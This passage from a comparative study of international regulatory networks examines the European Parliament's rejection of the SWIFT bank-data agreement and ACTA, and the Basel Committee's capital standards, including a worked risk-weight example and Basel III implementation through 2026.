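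The governments had therefore adopted a version of one of the two remedies Anderson and Sands had proposed, wider consultation, and ignored the other, a role for Congress. The Council's survival may mean that a regulator network does not need legislative approval if its agenda is public and anyone can comment on it. But the Council also had an easier job. It dealt with 29 initiatives instead of 300 items and with one neighbour instead of two, and it avoided both migration politics and the symbolism of a united North America. Any of these differences could explain why Congress left it alone.

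## Two agreements the European Parliament rejected: bank data in 2010 and anti-counterfeiting in 2012

The US Congress never voted on the Security and Prosperity Partnership and could only threaten its budget. The European Parliament has more direct power because the EU has needed its consent for many international agreements since the Lisbon Treaty took effect on 1 December 2009. In February 2010 Parliament rejected an agreement that gave the United States access to European bank data, but it approved a revised version five months later. In July 2012 it rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which was never revived. Governments had negotiated both agreements in private, and members of Parliament (MEPs) had complained about this each time, so secrecy alone can't explain the different outcomes.

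### A secret programme and a nine-month agreement

SWIFT, a Belgian company owned by banks, carries the messages that banks send each other to move money. A message can include the names and account numbers of the payer and the recipient. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to subpoena these messages for its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. It could do so because SWIFT kept a full copy of them on a server in the United States. SWIFT handled about 80 per cent of the world's electronic transfers, according to the European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010), so the subpoenas reached the payments of many Europeans with no connection to the United States.

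The public learned of the programme from the press in 2006. European data protection authorities objected, and in 2007 the Treasury gave the EU written assurances about how it would use the data. SWIFT then reorganised its network so that, from January 2010, it would store messages between European banks only in Europe, beyond the reach of a US subpoena. The United States asked for an agreement to restore its access, and in July 2009 the Council of EU governments authorised negotiations.

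The governments signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before Parliament gained its power of consent. It was to apply provisionally from 1 February to 31 October 2010. The date made it look as though the governments were dodging Parliament, though they may only have wanted to avoid a gap in the data when SWIFT moved its storage. Signing early gained them very little, because the agreement still had to be formally concluded, which now required Parliament's consent. Parliament would therefore vote on an agreement that was already in operation.

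### The vote of February 2010

Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, a Dutch liberal, was Parliament's rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's recommendation. She recommended rejecting the agreement. In a statement that Out-Law reported, she said that the Council had not been tough enough on data protection and that the rules on transferring and storing data were out of proportion to the security they were meant to provide.

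Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, and Timothy Geithner, the treasury secretary, urged Parliament to approve the agreement. Two conservative groups tried to postpone the vote and lost by 305 votes to 290, according to Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*. On 11 February MEPs then rejected the agreement by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, according to the European Parliament.

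Eleven days later the Council told the United States that it was ending provisional application of the agreement. The European Commission (2010) noted that the Treasury had received no data under the agreement and still could not reach the messages on SWIFT's European server. The rejection therefore left the US government without those messages until the two sides could reach another agreement.

### What changed by July

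In May the European Parliament set out its demands in its *Resolution on the Recommendation from the Commission to the Council* (2010). MEPs welcomed a "new spirit of cooperation" from the Commission and the governments. They wanted a judicial authority in the EU to receive US requests, EU appointees to supervise how US officials used the data, and a limit on bulk transfers. They also wanted the EU eventually to extract the data on its own territory and send only what was relevant.

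The two sides signed a revised agreement on 28 June. The table compares its clauses, from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement between the European Union* (2010), with those in the Council's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2009).

| Subject | Interim agreement, November 2009 | Revised agreement, June 2010 |
|---|---|---|
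| Who checks a US request | An authority of the member state where SWIFT is based or stores the data | Europol, the EU's police agency |
| What a request must show | Data needed for an ongoing investigation of specific conduct, kept as narrow as possible | Categories of data and why they are necessary, kept as narrow as possible |
| Transfers in bulk | Expressly allowed if SWIFT could not pick out the specific data | No express clause, but no ban |
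| Data on the Single Euro Payments Area, a scheme for euro transfers within Europe | No exclusion | US requests may not seek it |
| Who watches US searches | Joint reviews, with no standing outside overseer | Joint reviews, plus independent overseers who can block a search, including one appointed by the Commission |
| Storage of data that no search has picked out | Up to five years | Up to five years, with a yearly check on whether less would do |
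| Storage of data found in a search | As long as the rules of the agency holding it allow | No longer than the investigation or prosecution needs |
| Passing on information about EU citizens or residents to third countries | No consent needed from their government | Prior consent of their government, except in an emergency or under existing protocols |
| Individual remedies | Confirmation of checks made within the EU | Checks at the US Treasury too, and a procedure for correcting, deleting or blocking data |
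| Duration | Nine months | Five years, then automatic one-year extensions |

The overseers were probably the biggest gain. They could examine searches in real time, ask what a search had to do with terrorism, and stop it. Under the interim agreement, Europeans would mostly have had to trust the Treasury between reviews. The Commission's appointee needed US agreement and a US security clearance. That is unsurprising for someone working inside an intelligence programme, but it limited the EU's choice.

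The revised agreement still allowed bulk data transfers, despite Parliament's objections. SWIFT could not search the contents of its messages, so it couldn't pick out one suspect's payments. To trace a man in Madrid, the Treasury might request every message of a certain type sent from Spain in a given period, load them all into its own database, and search for him there. In May, MEPs had declared that no later oversight could repair such a transfer, because it broke basic principles of data protection as soon as it happened. The revised agreement also dropped the condition that each request rest on an ongoing investigation, although the bulk clause had left that condition with little effect.

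Europol was also an odd choice to check the requests, because it is a police agency and Parliament had asked for a judicial authority. It could request searches of the same data and receive leads from them, so it had an interest in the transfers continuing. The new remedies were also limited, because both versions stated that the agreement created no rights for any person. Europeans with complaints still depended on existing US law.

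Parliament approved the revised agreement on 8 July by 484 votes to 109, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *EU/USA Agreement* (2010). It asked the Commission to propose three candidates for the EU overseer's post, from whom Parliament and the Council could choose. Alexander Alvaro, the German liberal who had become rapporteur, said the concessions would better guarantee Europeans' rights, according to MaltaToday's *EP clears way for reworked SWIFT deal* (2010). European Digital Rights, an association of civil liberties groups, objected in *SWIFT agreement adopted by the European Parliament* that MEPs had abandoned their February position, which is hard to deny on bulk data.

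### Whether Europol's checks worked

Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, made up of representatives of national data protection authorities, inspected the new checks within months and reported in March 2011. According to EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review*, the four US requests that the body examined described broad types of data too abstractly for Europol to establish whether the requests were as narrow as possible, yet Europol had approved all four. US officials had given some of the justification orally, on condition that Europol's staff took no notes, so the inspectors could not check that part.

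More detailed requests could solve some of this, and the supervisory body asked for them. But in a later follow-up it described a "clear tension" between narrow requests and a programme that depended on massive data sets, mostly about people who were not under suspicion. It left legislators to resolve that tension, as Statewatch's *Implementation of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement* records. In 2015 it again found a massive and regular transfer of data to the United States, according to Statewatch's *Report on the Europol's implementation of the TFTP agreement*.

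The EU's own privacy regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), was more favorable in 2019. Its inspectors reviewed the six latest US requests and Europol's analysis of each (EDPS, 2019). They concluded that Europol generally checked the requests well, according to eucrim's *Compliance with Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme Agreement*. They also made eight recommendations. The inspectors did not assess the agreement itself, so the requests may have remained very broad even if Europol was checking them carefully by then.

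Outside scrutiny on the US side was also limited. The European Commission's (2012) report on a joint review relied on written answers from the Treasury, interviews and public documents. The review teams had not tested the system or its log files themselves.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 July 2010 on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010) asked the Commission to submit, within a year of the agreement's start, a framework for extracting data in the EU. The Commission decided in 2013 not to propose such a system, so the promised European alternative was never created. That October, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, Parliament called for the agreement's suspension, but the Commission declined. Parliament had the most power before it gave its consent. Once it had consented for five years with automatic extensions, it could only ask for the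 agreement to be suspended.

### An agreement outside the trade organisations

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was meant to make countries enforce copyright, trademarks and other intellectual property rights more strictly. It covered border seizures, damages in civil courts, criminal penalties for commercial-scale counterfeiting and piracy, and enforcement on the internet. Japan and the United States started the initiative. Eleven rounds of formal talks ran from June 2008 to November 2010 and included Australia, Canada, the EU, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2012). The Commission negotiated for the EU, and the government holding the Council's rotating presidency represented the member states.

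Two organisations already dealt with intellectual property. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a binding agreement on it, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the United Nations agency for the field. Both had more than 150 members and usually decided by consensus. Brazil, India and other developing countries opposed stricter enforcement, so a proposal like ACTA would probably have stalled there. The negotiators said that a separate agreement was more flexible and let willing countries move ahead. Critics said that the negotiators had picked a forum without their opponents in it.

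The decision made it easier for the participants to agree but limited what the agreement could achieve. Parliament's civil liberties committee pointed out that China, Pakistan, Russia and Brazil, where it believed the worst infringements occurred, had not been invited and were unlikely to join later. Most participants already had fairly strict rules. They seem to have hoped that other countries would adopt the standard under pressure in later trade deals, but those countries would then be accepting rules they had no part in writing.

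### Secret drafts and selected readers

For almost two years the governments published summaries of the talks but no draft. In 2009 the US government refused a freedom of information request for documents, citing national security, although the agreement dealt with counterfeit goods and copyright. US officials could, however, consult industry advisers with security clearance, and in 2009 they showed draft internet provisions to around 40 people who had signed non-disclosure agreements. Most worked for companies or their law firms, though a few came from civil society groups. As with the North American Competitiveness Council, some companies had access to the process that the public lacked.

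Everyone else relied on leaks. WikiLeaks published an early discussion paper in May 2008, and a full draft showing which government had proposed what appeared online in March 2010. Leaked internet provisions included cutting off repeat copyright infringers as an example of a policy for service providers. This caused alarm because France had recently passed a similar law.

In March 2010, Parliament adopted a resolution demanding more openness. In April, the negotiators published an official draft that did not show which country had made each proposal. The final agreement did not mention disconnection. Outside pressure following the leaks may have helped remove it, but so may disagreements between the governments over the internet chapter.

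The negotiators defended confidentiality as normal in trade talks, where a government is reluctant to offer a concession if the affected industry will hear of it the same day. The Commission added that it could not release a joint draft without its partners' agreement. These are reasonable arguments for private bargaining in general.

The argument for secrecy is less convincing as a defence of how the governments handled ACTA. WIPO publishes drafts of the treaties that its members negotiate, so talks on this subject did not require secrecy. Showing the text to selected companies also weakened the claim that only governments could see it. A rule on the duties of internet providers can affect anyone who goes online, whereas a tariff concession mainly affects companies. Parliament's civil liberties committee acknowledged that the Commission had made efforts to inform MEPs, but thought that it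 had interpreted transparency very narrowly and acted only under pressure from Parliament and civil society.

### The US plan to join without Congress

The Office of the US Trade Representative intended to join ACTA as an executive agreement without a vote of Congress, arguing that the agreement required no change in US law. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Lawrence Lessig objected in 2010 that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate both intellectual property and foreign commerce, so the president could not bind the country in these fields without Congress. In October 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, pressed President Obama on the same point.

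In March 2012 the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, gave Wyden a different justification. He treated a 2008 statute, in which Congress had told the executive branch to work with other countries on enforcement, as approval in advance. Critics replied that a general instruction to cooperate was not consent to a text that did not yet exist. Nobody settled the dispute, because the United States signed ACTA but never ratified it.

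The EU's procedure gave the agreement's opponents an advantage. Campaigners in the US first had to argue that Congress should have a vote at all, while those in Europe knew that Parliament would hold one and could go straight to lobbying its members.

### The protests and the vote of July 2012

The EU and 22 of its 27 member states signed ACTA in Tokyo on 26 January 2012. Tens of thousands of people were already protesting in Polish cities. Kader Arif, a French socialist, resigned as Parliament's rapporteur on ACTA the same day and condemned the whole process. Boing Boing (2012) quotes his complaints, which began with "no consultation of the civil society, lack of transparency since the beginning of negotiations".

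Protests spread across Europe in February. Poland suspended ratification, several other governments followed, and Germany put off signing. According to the Benton Institute's *European Parliament rejects ACTA*, Parliament faced unprecedented direct lobbying, including thousands of emails and phone calls, and received a petition with 2.8 million signatures from around the world.

David Martin, a Scottish Labour member, took over as rapporteur. CLEPA's *ACTA* reported that he first wanted to refer the agreement to the EU's Court of Justice and, while waiting, write an interim report with questions for the Commission and the governments. His committee decided not to make its own referral, though the Commission announced one. In April Martin recommended rejection. The trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, asked MEPs to wait for the Court, according to EurActiv's *EU Parliament Rejects Anti-Piracy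 Treaty*, and conservative members made a last attempt to postpone the vote for the same reason, but neither effort succeeded.

On 4 July 2012, Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The European Parliament's *EU/Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland* (2012) noted that this was the first time Parliament had used its Lisbon Treaty power to reject an international trade agreement, and that neither the EU nor any individual member state could join after the vote. MEPs were less united than the margin suggests. The trade committee had backed rejection by only 19 votes to 12, and the industry committee by 31 to 25. Many of the agreement's defenders probably abstained once they could no longer delay the vote.

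Alan Drewsen of the International Trademark Association said he expected ACTA to go ahead without the EU (Associated Press, *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty*, 2012). The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect. Japan ratified it in October 2012, and no other signatory appears to have done so since. Australia's parliamentary committee on treaties had followed the European votes closely (Parliament of Australia, *Report 126*), and it advised against ratifying before the government had assessed the costs and benefits. The EU's rejection may have discouraged others by making the agreement less valuable, but it can't fully explain why the United States, which had pushed hard for ACTA, abandoned it.

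### Secrecy or substance

Arif and Martin both wanted Parliament to reject ACTA, but for different reasons. Arif objected first to the process. Martin did not object to secrecy in his written explanation. He accepted that counterfeiting was a serious and growing problem, but thought the agreement was too vague to protect citizens. He said it was unclear what counted as "commercial scale", what internet providers would have to do, and whether customs officers might stop legal generic medicines in transit. He concluded that the threats to civil liberties far outweighed the benefits.

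Similarly, only two of the 34 points in the civil liberties committee's opinion deal mainly with openness and consultation, while most of the others concern privacy, free expression and legal certainty. Written opinions are an imperfect guide to motives, since MEPs facing re-election were also aware of the street protests. But they are evidence against the simple explanation that Parliament rejected ACTA because it was secret.

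Secrecy made ACTA's vague wording a bigger problem. When a treaty is unclear, courts and governments can consult its drafting history to see what the negotiators meant. The committee noted that not all of ACTA's preparatory work was public. A reader worried about the phrase "commercial scale" could not look up the discussion that had produced it and had to take the Commission's word that EU law would stay the same. The agreement might have been easier to defend if either its text had been precise or its drafting history had been public.

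Neither the text of ACTA nor the secrecy of its negotiation easily explains when Parliament turned against it. On 24 November 2010, with the text almost final and the secrecy already notorious, Parliament narrowly adopted a resolution that called ACTA a step in the right direction. Twenty months later it rejected essentially the same agreement by a large majority. Public attention had grown in the meantime. Part of that attention came from the United States, where Wikipedia and many other websites had shut down for a day in January 2012 to protest against two copyright bills. ACTA's opponents could then appeal to people who were already angry about internet regulation. Years of secrecy gave them a good argument, but Parliament might well have approved the agreement without this surge of public attention.

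On SWIFT, the rapporteur again gave substantive reasons for rejection, citing weak data protection and a lack of proportionality. Parliament's exclusion clearly mattered too. In a Greens/EFA statement, the British Green MEP Jean Lambert said that the Council had "sidelined" Parliament and that MEPs would not accept being treated as a junior partner. In September 2009 Parliament had asked for full access to the negotiating documents, and it repeated that request when it rejected the agreement.

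The July vote gives some idea of how much exclusion had mattered to MEPs. By then they had a much better working relationship with the Commission and the Council, but the United States would still receive data in bulk, which MEPs had called a breach of basic principles. If bulk transfer had been the decisive objection in February, many more than 109 members should have voted against in July. So recognition of Parliament's new role probably mattered a good deal to them. But the overseers and the new limits on sharing data were also real improvements, and some MEPs may have become nervous about leaving the United States without the data for longer.

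### Why only one agreement came back

In both cases, Parliament could approve or reject the agreement but not amend it, as Scoop's *European Parliament Rejects ACTA* explains for ACTA. MEPs could get a different text only if the negotiating governments reopened talks.

The interim SWIFT agreement had been signed, but it was due to expire within nine months, and the parties had already promised to work on a long-term successor. Parliament's veto came early enough for its demands to go straight into the negotiating mandate for that successor. The Commission could also truthfully tell the US side that MEPs had rejected one agreement and might reject another. This illustrates Putnam's point that a strict legislature can strengthen its own negotiator.

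ACTA was not renegotiated. Eleven parties had spent more than two years on a compromise, and most had signed it before Parliament voted. If the EU had asked for a narrower definition of commercial scale, the other parties could have reopened their own concessions, and every signatory would have had to approve the new version. Martin had suggested in April that renegotiation might be a way to protect intellectual property, but nobody took up the suggestion (European Parliament, 2012).

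The two cases differed in more than timing, and timing may not have been the main difference. The United States badly wanted data held on a server in Europe and could not get them through this programme without Parliament's consent. The EU also had only one partner to persuade. With ACTA, the Commission had spent months giving assurances that the agreement would leave EU law unchanged. If that was true, Europe lost little by staying out and had no urgent reason to repair the agreement. Even a late veto could have forced new talks on the bank data, which the United States badly needed, whereas an early veto of ACTA might have achieved nothing because the other side did not need the agreement.

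The best time to change ACTA was probably the spring of 2010, when the draft was public and the internet chapter was still being negotiated. Parliament asked for more transparency then and got some, but it did not list precise demands as it did in its resolution on bank data that May. By the time most MEPs had decided what was wrong with the text, they could only reject it.

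## The Basel Committee, a closed network of bank regulators that has lasted

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has met regularly since February 1975, and no legislature has ever had a seat or a vote. Officials from central banks and supervisory agencies agree in private on rules that affect how much banks can lend in most of the world. The Committee's survival suggests that exclusion alone does not bring such bodies down.

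The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich countries, created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974. That summer the West German bank Herstatt had failed, and foreign banks had lost money on currency trades after paying their half. According to the Committee's own history, an early aim was to make sure no bank operating abroad escaped supervision.

### A committee without legal powers

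The Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, including the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank. Under its *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force. According to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, the Charter is not a treaty and the Committee is not an international organisation, yet countries, including non-members, widely adopt its standards. The institute network, which links government bodies that test AI models, has a similar form.

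Senior officials, typically heads of banking supervision or deputy governors, decide by consensus. For major decisions, they also ask a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision to endorse the result. Members promise to put the standards into domestic rules by an agreed date and to let other members check that they have done so. They also promise to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests", which is difficult for officials who answer to one country.

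### The capital ratio, worked through for a small bank

The Committee's best-known standard is a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. Capital is, roughly, the money that a bank's owners have put in or left in as profit. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and other assets, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects how risky regulators think it is:

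capital ratio = capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

The 1988 accord, now known as Basel I, required international banks to have a capital ratio of at least 8 per cent by the end of 1992. This was the first such global minimum, according to the Bundesbank's *Basel framework*.

The table shows the capital ratio of an invented bank with 200 million euros in assets and 10.8 million in capital. It compares the ratio under the Basel I weights, the standard weights of Basel II (2004), and weights that the bank estimates with its own model. Basel II allowed such models if the supervisor approved them. The model's figures are also invented.

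| | Amount (€ million) | Basel I | Basel II, standard weights | Basel II, bank's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 40 | 0% → 0 | 0% → 0 | 0% → 0 |
| Home mortgages | 80 | 50% → 40 | 35% → 28 | 15% → 12 |
| Business loans | 80 | 100% → 80 | 100% → 80 | 60% → 48 |
| Risk-weighted assets | | 120 | 108 | 60 |
| Capital ratio | | 9% | 10% | 18% |
| Capital needed for 8% | | 9.6 | 8.64 | 4.8 |

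The bank has the same borrowers in every column, but its ratio doubles from the first to the last. Most disputes about the Basel standards are therefore about the weights or what counts as capital, and rarely about the 8 per cent minimum.

Basel III, the set of reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, uses an output floor to limit how much banks benefit from using their own models. A bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. With the Basel II weights kept for simplicity, the invented bank's floor is 78.3 million. Its capital ratio drops from 18 to 13.8 per cent, and it needs about 6.3 million in capital instead of 4.8 million.

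### Who can change the result

Suppose the Committee wants to change the weight for mortgages. Experts from the member institutions draft the change, and the Committee publishes it for comment, normally for 90 days. It then settles the text by consensus and, if the change is important enough, asks the governors and heads of supervision to endorse it. The new weight does not yet bind any bank.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies then propose a regulation under powers Congress has already given them. They invite comments again and vote on a final version, which can depart from the Committee's text. Congress does not have to approve the regulation, but it can pass a law to overturn it, and banks can sue. In *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*, Hill (December 2026) reported that banking groups had dropped a case over the Federal Reserve's tests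 of how banks would cope with a crisis, after the Federal Reserve opened the tests to more industry input.

In the EU, the main capital rules are legislation. The Commission proposes them, and the European Parliament and the Council can amend them line by line. Parliament therefore has more power over these rules than it had over SWIFT or ACTA, which it could only accept or reject.

EU legislators used that power in 2013, when they cut the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized companies by about 24 per cent, a discount that the Basel standard did not contain. If all the business loans in the example qualified, their weight would fall from 100 to about 76 per cent. This decision by elected politicians would raise the bank's ratio under the standard weights from 10 to about 12.1 per cent.

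The last step belongs to the national supervisor, who can tell a particular bank to hold more than the minimum.

### How participation grew

The Committee drafted Basel I quickly and with little outside involvement. It published a consultative paper in December 1987, and the governors approved the accord the following July. Basel II took much longer. The Committee published three drafts between 1999 and 2003, and the second drew more than 250 comment letters. The Committee must now consult on every standard, and it usually publishes the responses. However, the Charter does not require it to explain why it accepted or ignored a comment, and gives legislatures no role.

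By the 1990s almost every country with internationally active banks had adopted Basel I, although most of them had no seat on the Committee. In 2009, after the financial crisis had discredited the idea that a few rich countries knew best how to regulate banks, the Committee admitted China, India, Brazil and other large economies, growing from 13 member countries to 27 jurisdictions within a few months. Supervisors from elsewhere can comment on early ideas through a consultative group, but they don't take part in decisions.

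The third change was the publication of assessments. Since 2012, teams of officials from member countries have checked whether each member's rules match the standards, and the Committee publishes the results. By 2016 they had reviewed every member's rules on risk-based capital, and many members had corrected some of their rules during the reviews. But a bad grade carries no penalty. In 2014 reviewers rated the EU "materially non-compliant", one step above the lowest grade, partly because it gave banks a discount on the capital required for loans to small companies. The EU kept the discount and later extended it to larger loans.

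These changes mostly improved throughput legitimacy. An outsider can read the draft, send a letter and find out afterwards which countries complied. Only the new members gained a say in the decision.

### Whose comments change the text

Responding to a Basel consultation takes staff who can work through hundreds of pages on credit risk, so banks have a large advantage. In *The Interest Ecology of Financial Regulation* (2016), the political scientists Stefano Pagliari and Kevin Young found that business groups sent most of the responses to consultations on financial rules, while unions, consumer groups and other civil society organisations were a small minority.

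Researchers disagree about how much the banks' lobbying achieved. Ranjit Lall, in *From Failure to Failure* (2012), argues that large international banks captured Basel II, mainly because they reached the Committee first. Their lobby, the Institute of International Finance, had close contacts with the Committee while the basic design was still open. Smaller banks and banks from emerging economies joined in when only details could still change. The large banks wanted to use their own models, and they got much of what they asked for. In the invented example, that concession cuts the capital requirement from 8.64 million to 4.8 million.

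Young examined the same negotiations in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012) and was more sceptical. He found that the banks had exceptional access to the regulators but their success varied widely from issue to issue. For example, the Committee refused to let banks calculate their capital requirements with full models of their loan portfolios, which some banks had wanted since the 1990s. But in October 2003 it accepted one of their main demands, that capital should cover only unexpected losses, since banks already set money aside for the losses they expect.

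Part of the disagreement arises because influence is hard to measure. A researcher who compares consultation letters with the final text will miss whatever the banks achieved before the first draft, and will count a change as a victory for the banks even if the regulators wanted it anyway. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that open consultation balanced the interests involved, but not to show that the banks wrote the rules.

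The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, prompted one of the clearest changes to the draft of Basel II. In October 2001 he called it unacceptable because it would make loans to Germany's small companies more expensive. The following July the Committee agreed on lower requirements for such loans. Schröder had no seat on the Committee, but the EU had to turn Basel II into legislation, which Germany could seriously obstruct. This gave him influence over the draft, much as the two-level game predicts.

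### Why the Committee lasted

The Basel Committee's work was narrow at first. A few dozen officials dealt with banks and, for Basel I, mainly with the minimum capital ratio. They had similar training and faced similar problems, and many of them met for years. This made agreement easier, as the designers of the Security and Prosperity Partnership had hoped it would for their own working groups.

Members also gained from sharing the same rules. Capital usually costs a bank more than deposits do, so a bank with a lower requirement can lend more cheaply. A regulator who raises the requirement alone makes domestic banks safer but puts them at a disadvantage abroad. A common minimum removes much of that disadvantage. The gains were unequal, though. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), argue that US politicians wanted stricter rules at home without handicapping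 US banks, and so pushed the cost onto foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones.

Regulators could answer the charge that they were making law in secret by pointing to domestic procedure. In January 2017 Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican on the House committee that oversees banking, wrote to Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve, objecting that the Federal Reserve was negotiating with "global bureaucrats in foreign lands" without authority. Yellen replied that the standards bound nobody in the United States until US agencies adopted them through the usual public process. The Committee finished Basel III that December, with the Federal Reserve still taking part.

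The Bush administration had defended the Partnership in almost the same words and fared much worse. One difference is that Congress had authorised this kind of work by bank regulators. In 1983 it passed a law directing the US agencies to set minimum capital levels for banks and to encourage other countries to strengthen theirs. The agencies could therefore carry out most of what they agreed in Basel without asking Congress for new powers.

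Funding was another difference. The Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income, and the two other agencies rely mainly on fees from banks. An amendment to an annual funding bill, like the one Hunter and Kaptur aimed at the Partnership, would not have stopped any of them from sending officials to Basel. The Committee's survival therefore reflects slightly less well on it, since it lasted partly because its critics had no easy way to stop its work.

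### The crisis of 2008

A closed body's legitimacy usually depends on its results, and the Committee's results in 2008 were terrible. The Committee acknowledges that banks entered the crisis with too little capital and cash. At the height of the crisis, many people stopped believing the capital ratios that banks reported. US rules, and later Basel II, gave top-rated mortgage securities a risk weight of 20 per cent, so a bank needed only $1.60 of capital for every $100 of these securities, some of which turned out to be nearly worthless.

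When the crisis began, US banks were still operating under rules derived from Basel I, and European banks had only just started to switch to Basel II, so Basel II was not the main cause. But the crisis discredited Basel II's reliance on ratings and banks' own models.

Governments responded by giving the Committee more work, because they needed higher standards that applied in many countries at once and no other body could write them. At a summit in Seoul in November 2010, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed Basel III, which required banks to hold more and better capital and added requirements for cash. Their endorsement also gave the new standards some input legitimacy that Basel II had lacked, at least through elected heads of government.

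The Committee survived a major failure because governments still needed what it was supposed to produce, which complicates the claim that output legitimacy kept it alive.

### Basel III in the United States and the EU

The last part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, has been much harder to carry out. It includes the output floor and new rules for market risk, meaning possible losses on the securities and derivatives that a bank trades. Members had promised to apply all of it from January 2023, a year later than first planned because of the pandemic.

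The US agencies published their proposal only in July 2023. It would have raised large banks' capital requirements by up to 20 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). Banks lobbied hard against it and ran television advertisements warning that loans would become more expensive. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, proposed an increase of about 9 per cent for the largest banks, but the agencies never issued that version. After the change of administration, the agencies started again and published a new proposal in March 2026, following what the law firm Debevoise (2026) describes as "significant backlash". It would cut the largest banks' requirements by about 5 per cent.

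The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) presented the plan as a way to match capital more closely to risk, and noted that banks would still hold far more capital than before the 2008 crisis. Banks wanted further changes, including one to the treatment of credit lines that a bank may cancel at any time, such as unused credit card limits. Banks currently need no capital for these, and the proposal would count 10 per cent of the unused amount as if customers had borrowed it. Banks replied that they might have to offer less credit, while regulators doubted that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis.

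The US rules were still unfinished in early December 2026. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt them that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). She called them long overdue, more than ten years after agreement on the core standards (Capital, *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*).

The EU moved earlier. It has applied everything except the market risk rules since January 2025, though it is phasing in the output floor. It postponed those rules twice, to January 2027, to see what other countries would do. When the Commission announced the second delay in June 2025, the financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, said that the EU "shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom", as quoted in EUbusiness' *Basel III market risk prudential requirements postponed*.

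A year later the Commission decided to start the rules on time but cancel much of their effect for three years. Its main tool is a multiplier that reduces a bank's new requirement. If the new rules would raise a bank's requirement for market risk from 100 to 130 million euros, the multiplier would bring it back to roughly 100 million. The banks' lobby AFME (2026) welcomed the measure. According to a document published by the Council of the EU, the reasons were that the US proposal departed from the Basel text and had no starting date, and that European banks might suffer if they alone followed the standard.

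Legislators had some role in this decision. An earlier EU law had given the Commission the power to make such adjustments, and Parliament and the Council had three months, extendable to six, to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. Both were still examining the measure in August, according to Mondaq's *Daily FSR Update* (2026). Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported that in early December the Commission was still working on permanent changes.

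The output floor may be the next problem. US regulators want the largest banks to use a single set of calculations, with standard methods for credit risk, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). The floor matters more to European banks because they rely much more on their own models. The US decision to reject the floor left the EU with difficult choices, according to Wilkes's *Europe's next chore* (2026).

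The banks objected to the cost of the rules and hardly at all to the Committee's closed proceedings, and they won concessions through open procedures in Washington and Brussels. This damaged the Committee's credibility. Each large member now has good reason to doubt that the others will apply a standard in full and on time.

### Which conditions a closed network needs

A narrow subject and shared expertise help but don't seem to be enough. NAFTA's working groups had both, and many stalled. Shared expertise can even be a weakness, as it was before 2008, when regulators and banks trusted similar models too much.

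It seems more important that officials already have the legal powers and money to carry out what they agree. The bank regulators mostly had these, but the Partnership's officials did not have them for their larger items, and their programme had achieved little after four years.

Members must also stand to lose something by acting alone. A bank regulator who ignores the Basel standards risks a weaker banking system or retaliation from other countries, whereas the EU could reject ACTA and lose little. This condition is probably the best explanation for why the Committee survived the 2008 financial crisis, when its results could not have saved it.

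The third condition is that someone outside the network can change or refuse a rule before it binds anyone. Without that power, Yellen would have had no good answer to McHenry. The condition doesn't require a vote on every standard, since Congress has never held one, but the power has to be real. MEPs amended the capital rules, which gave them less reason to attack the Committee itself.

These conditions come from a handful of cases, so they are at best a reasonable guess. The Committee has also benefited from obscurity. Its rules apply to banks, and a family that pays slightly more for a mortgage because of a risk weight is unlikely to trace the cost to a meeting in Basel. ACTA's negotiators lost that obscurity once people believed the agreement would affect their own use of the internet.

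The second and third conditions also work against each other. Domestic control makes the Committee easier to accept, but every national exception makes the rules less uniform and gives the other members less reason to follow them. For example, the Commission justified the EU's multiplier by pointing to what the United States had done.

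## What experiments show about exclusion and public acceptance

Few people have heard of the Basel Committee, so its survival is weak evidence that the public would accept closed meetings if it knew about them. Apart from the protests against ACTA, most objections in the earlier cases came from legislators and organised groups, who lose influence when governments leave them out. Ordinary people might not mind being left out. Political scientists have tested this with experiments inside opinion surveys, mostly about climate, economic and security bodies. Participants generally prefer open bodies to closed ones, but how strongly depends heavily on what the researchers compare the closed body with.

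### How the experiments work

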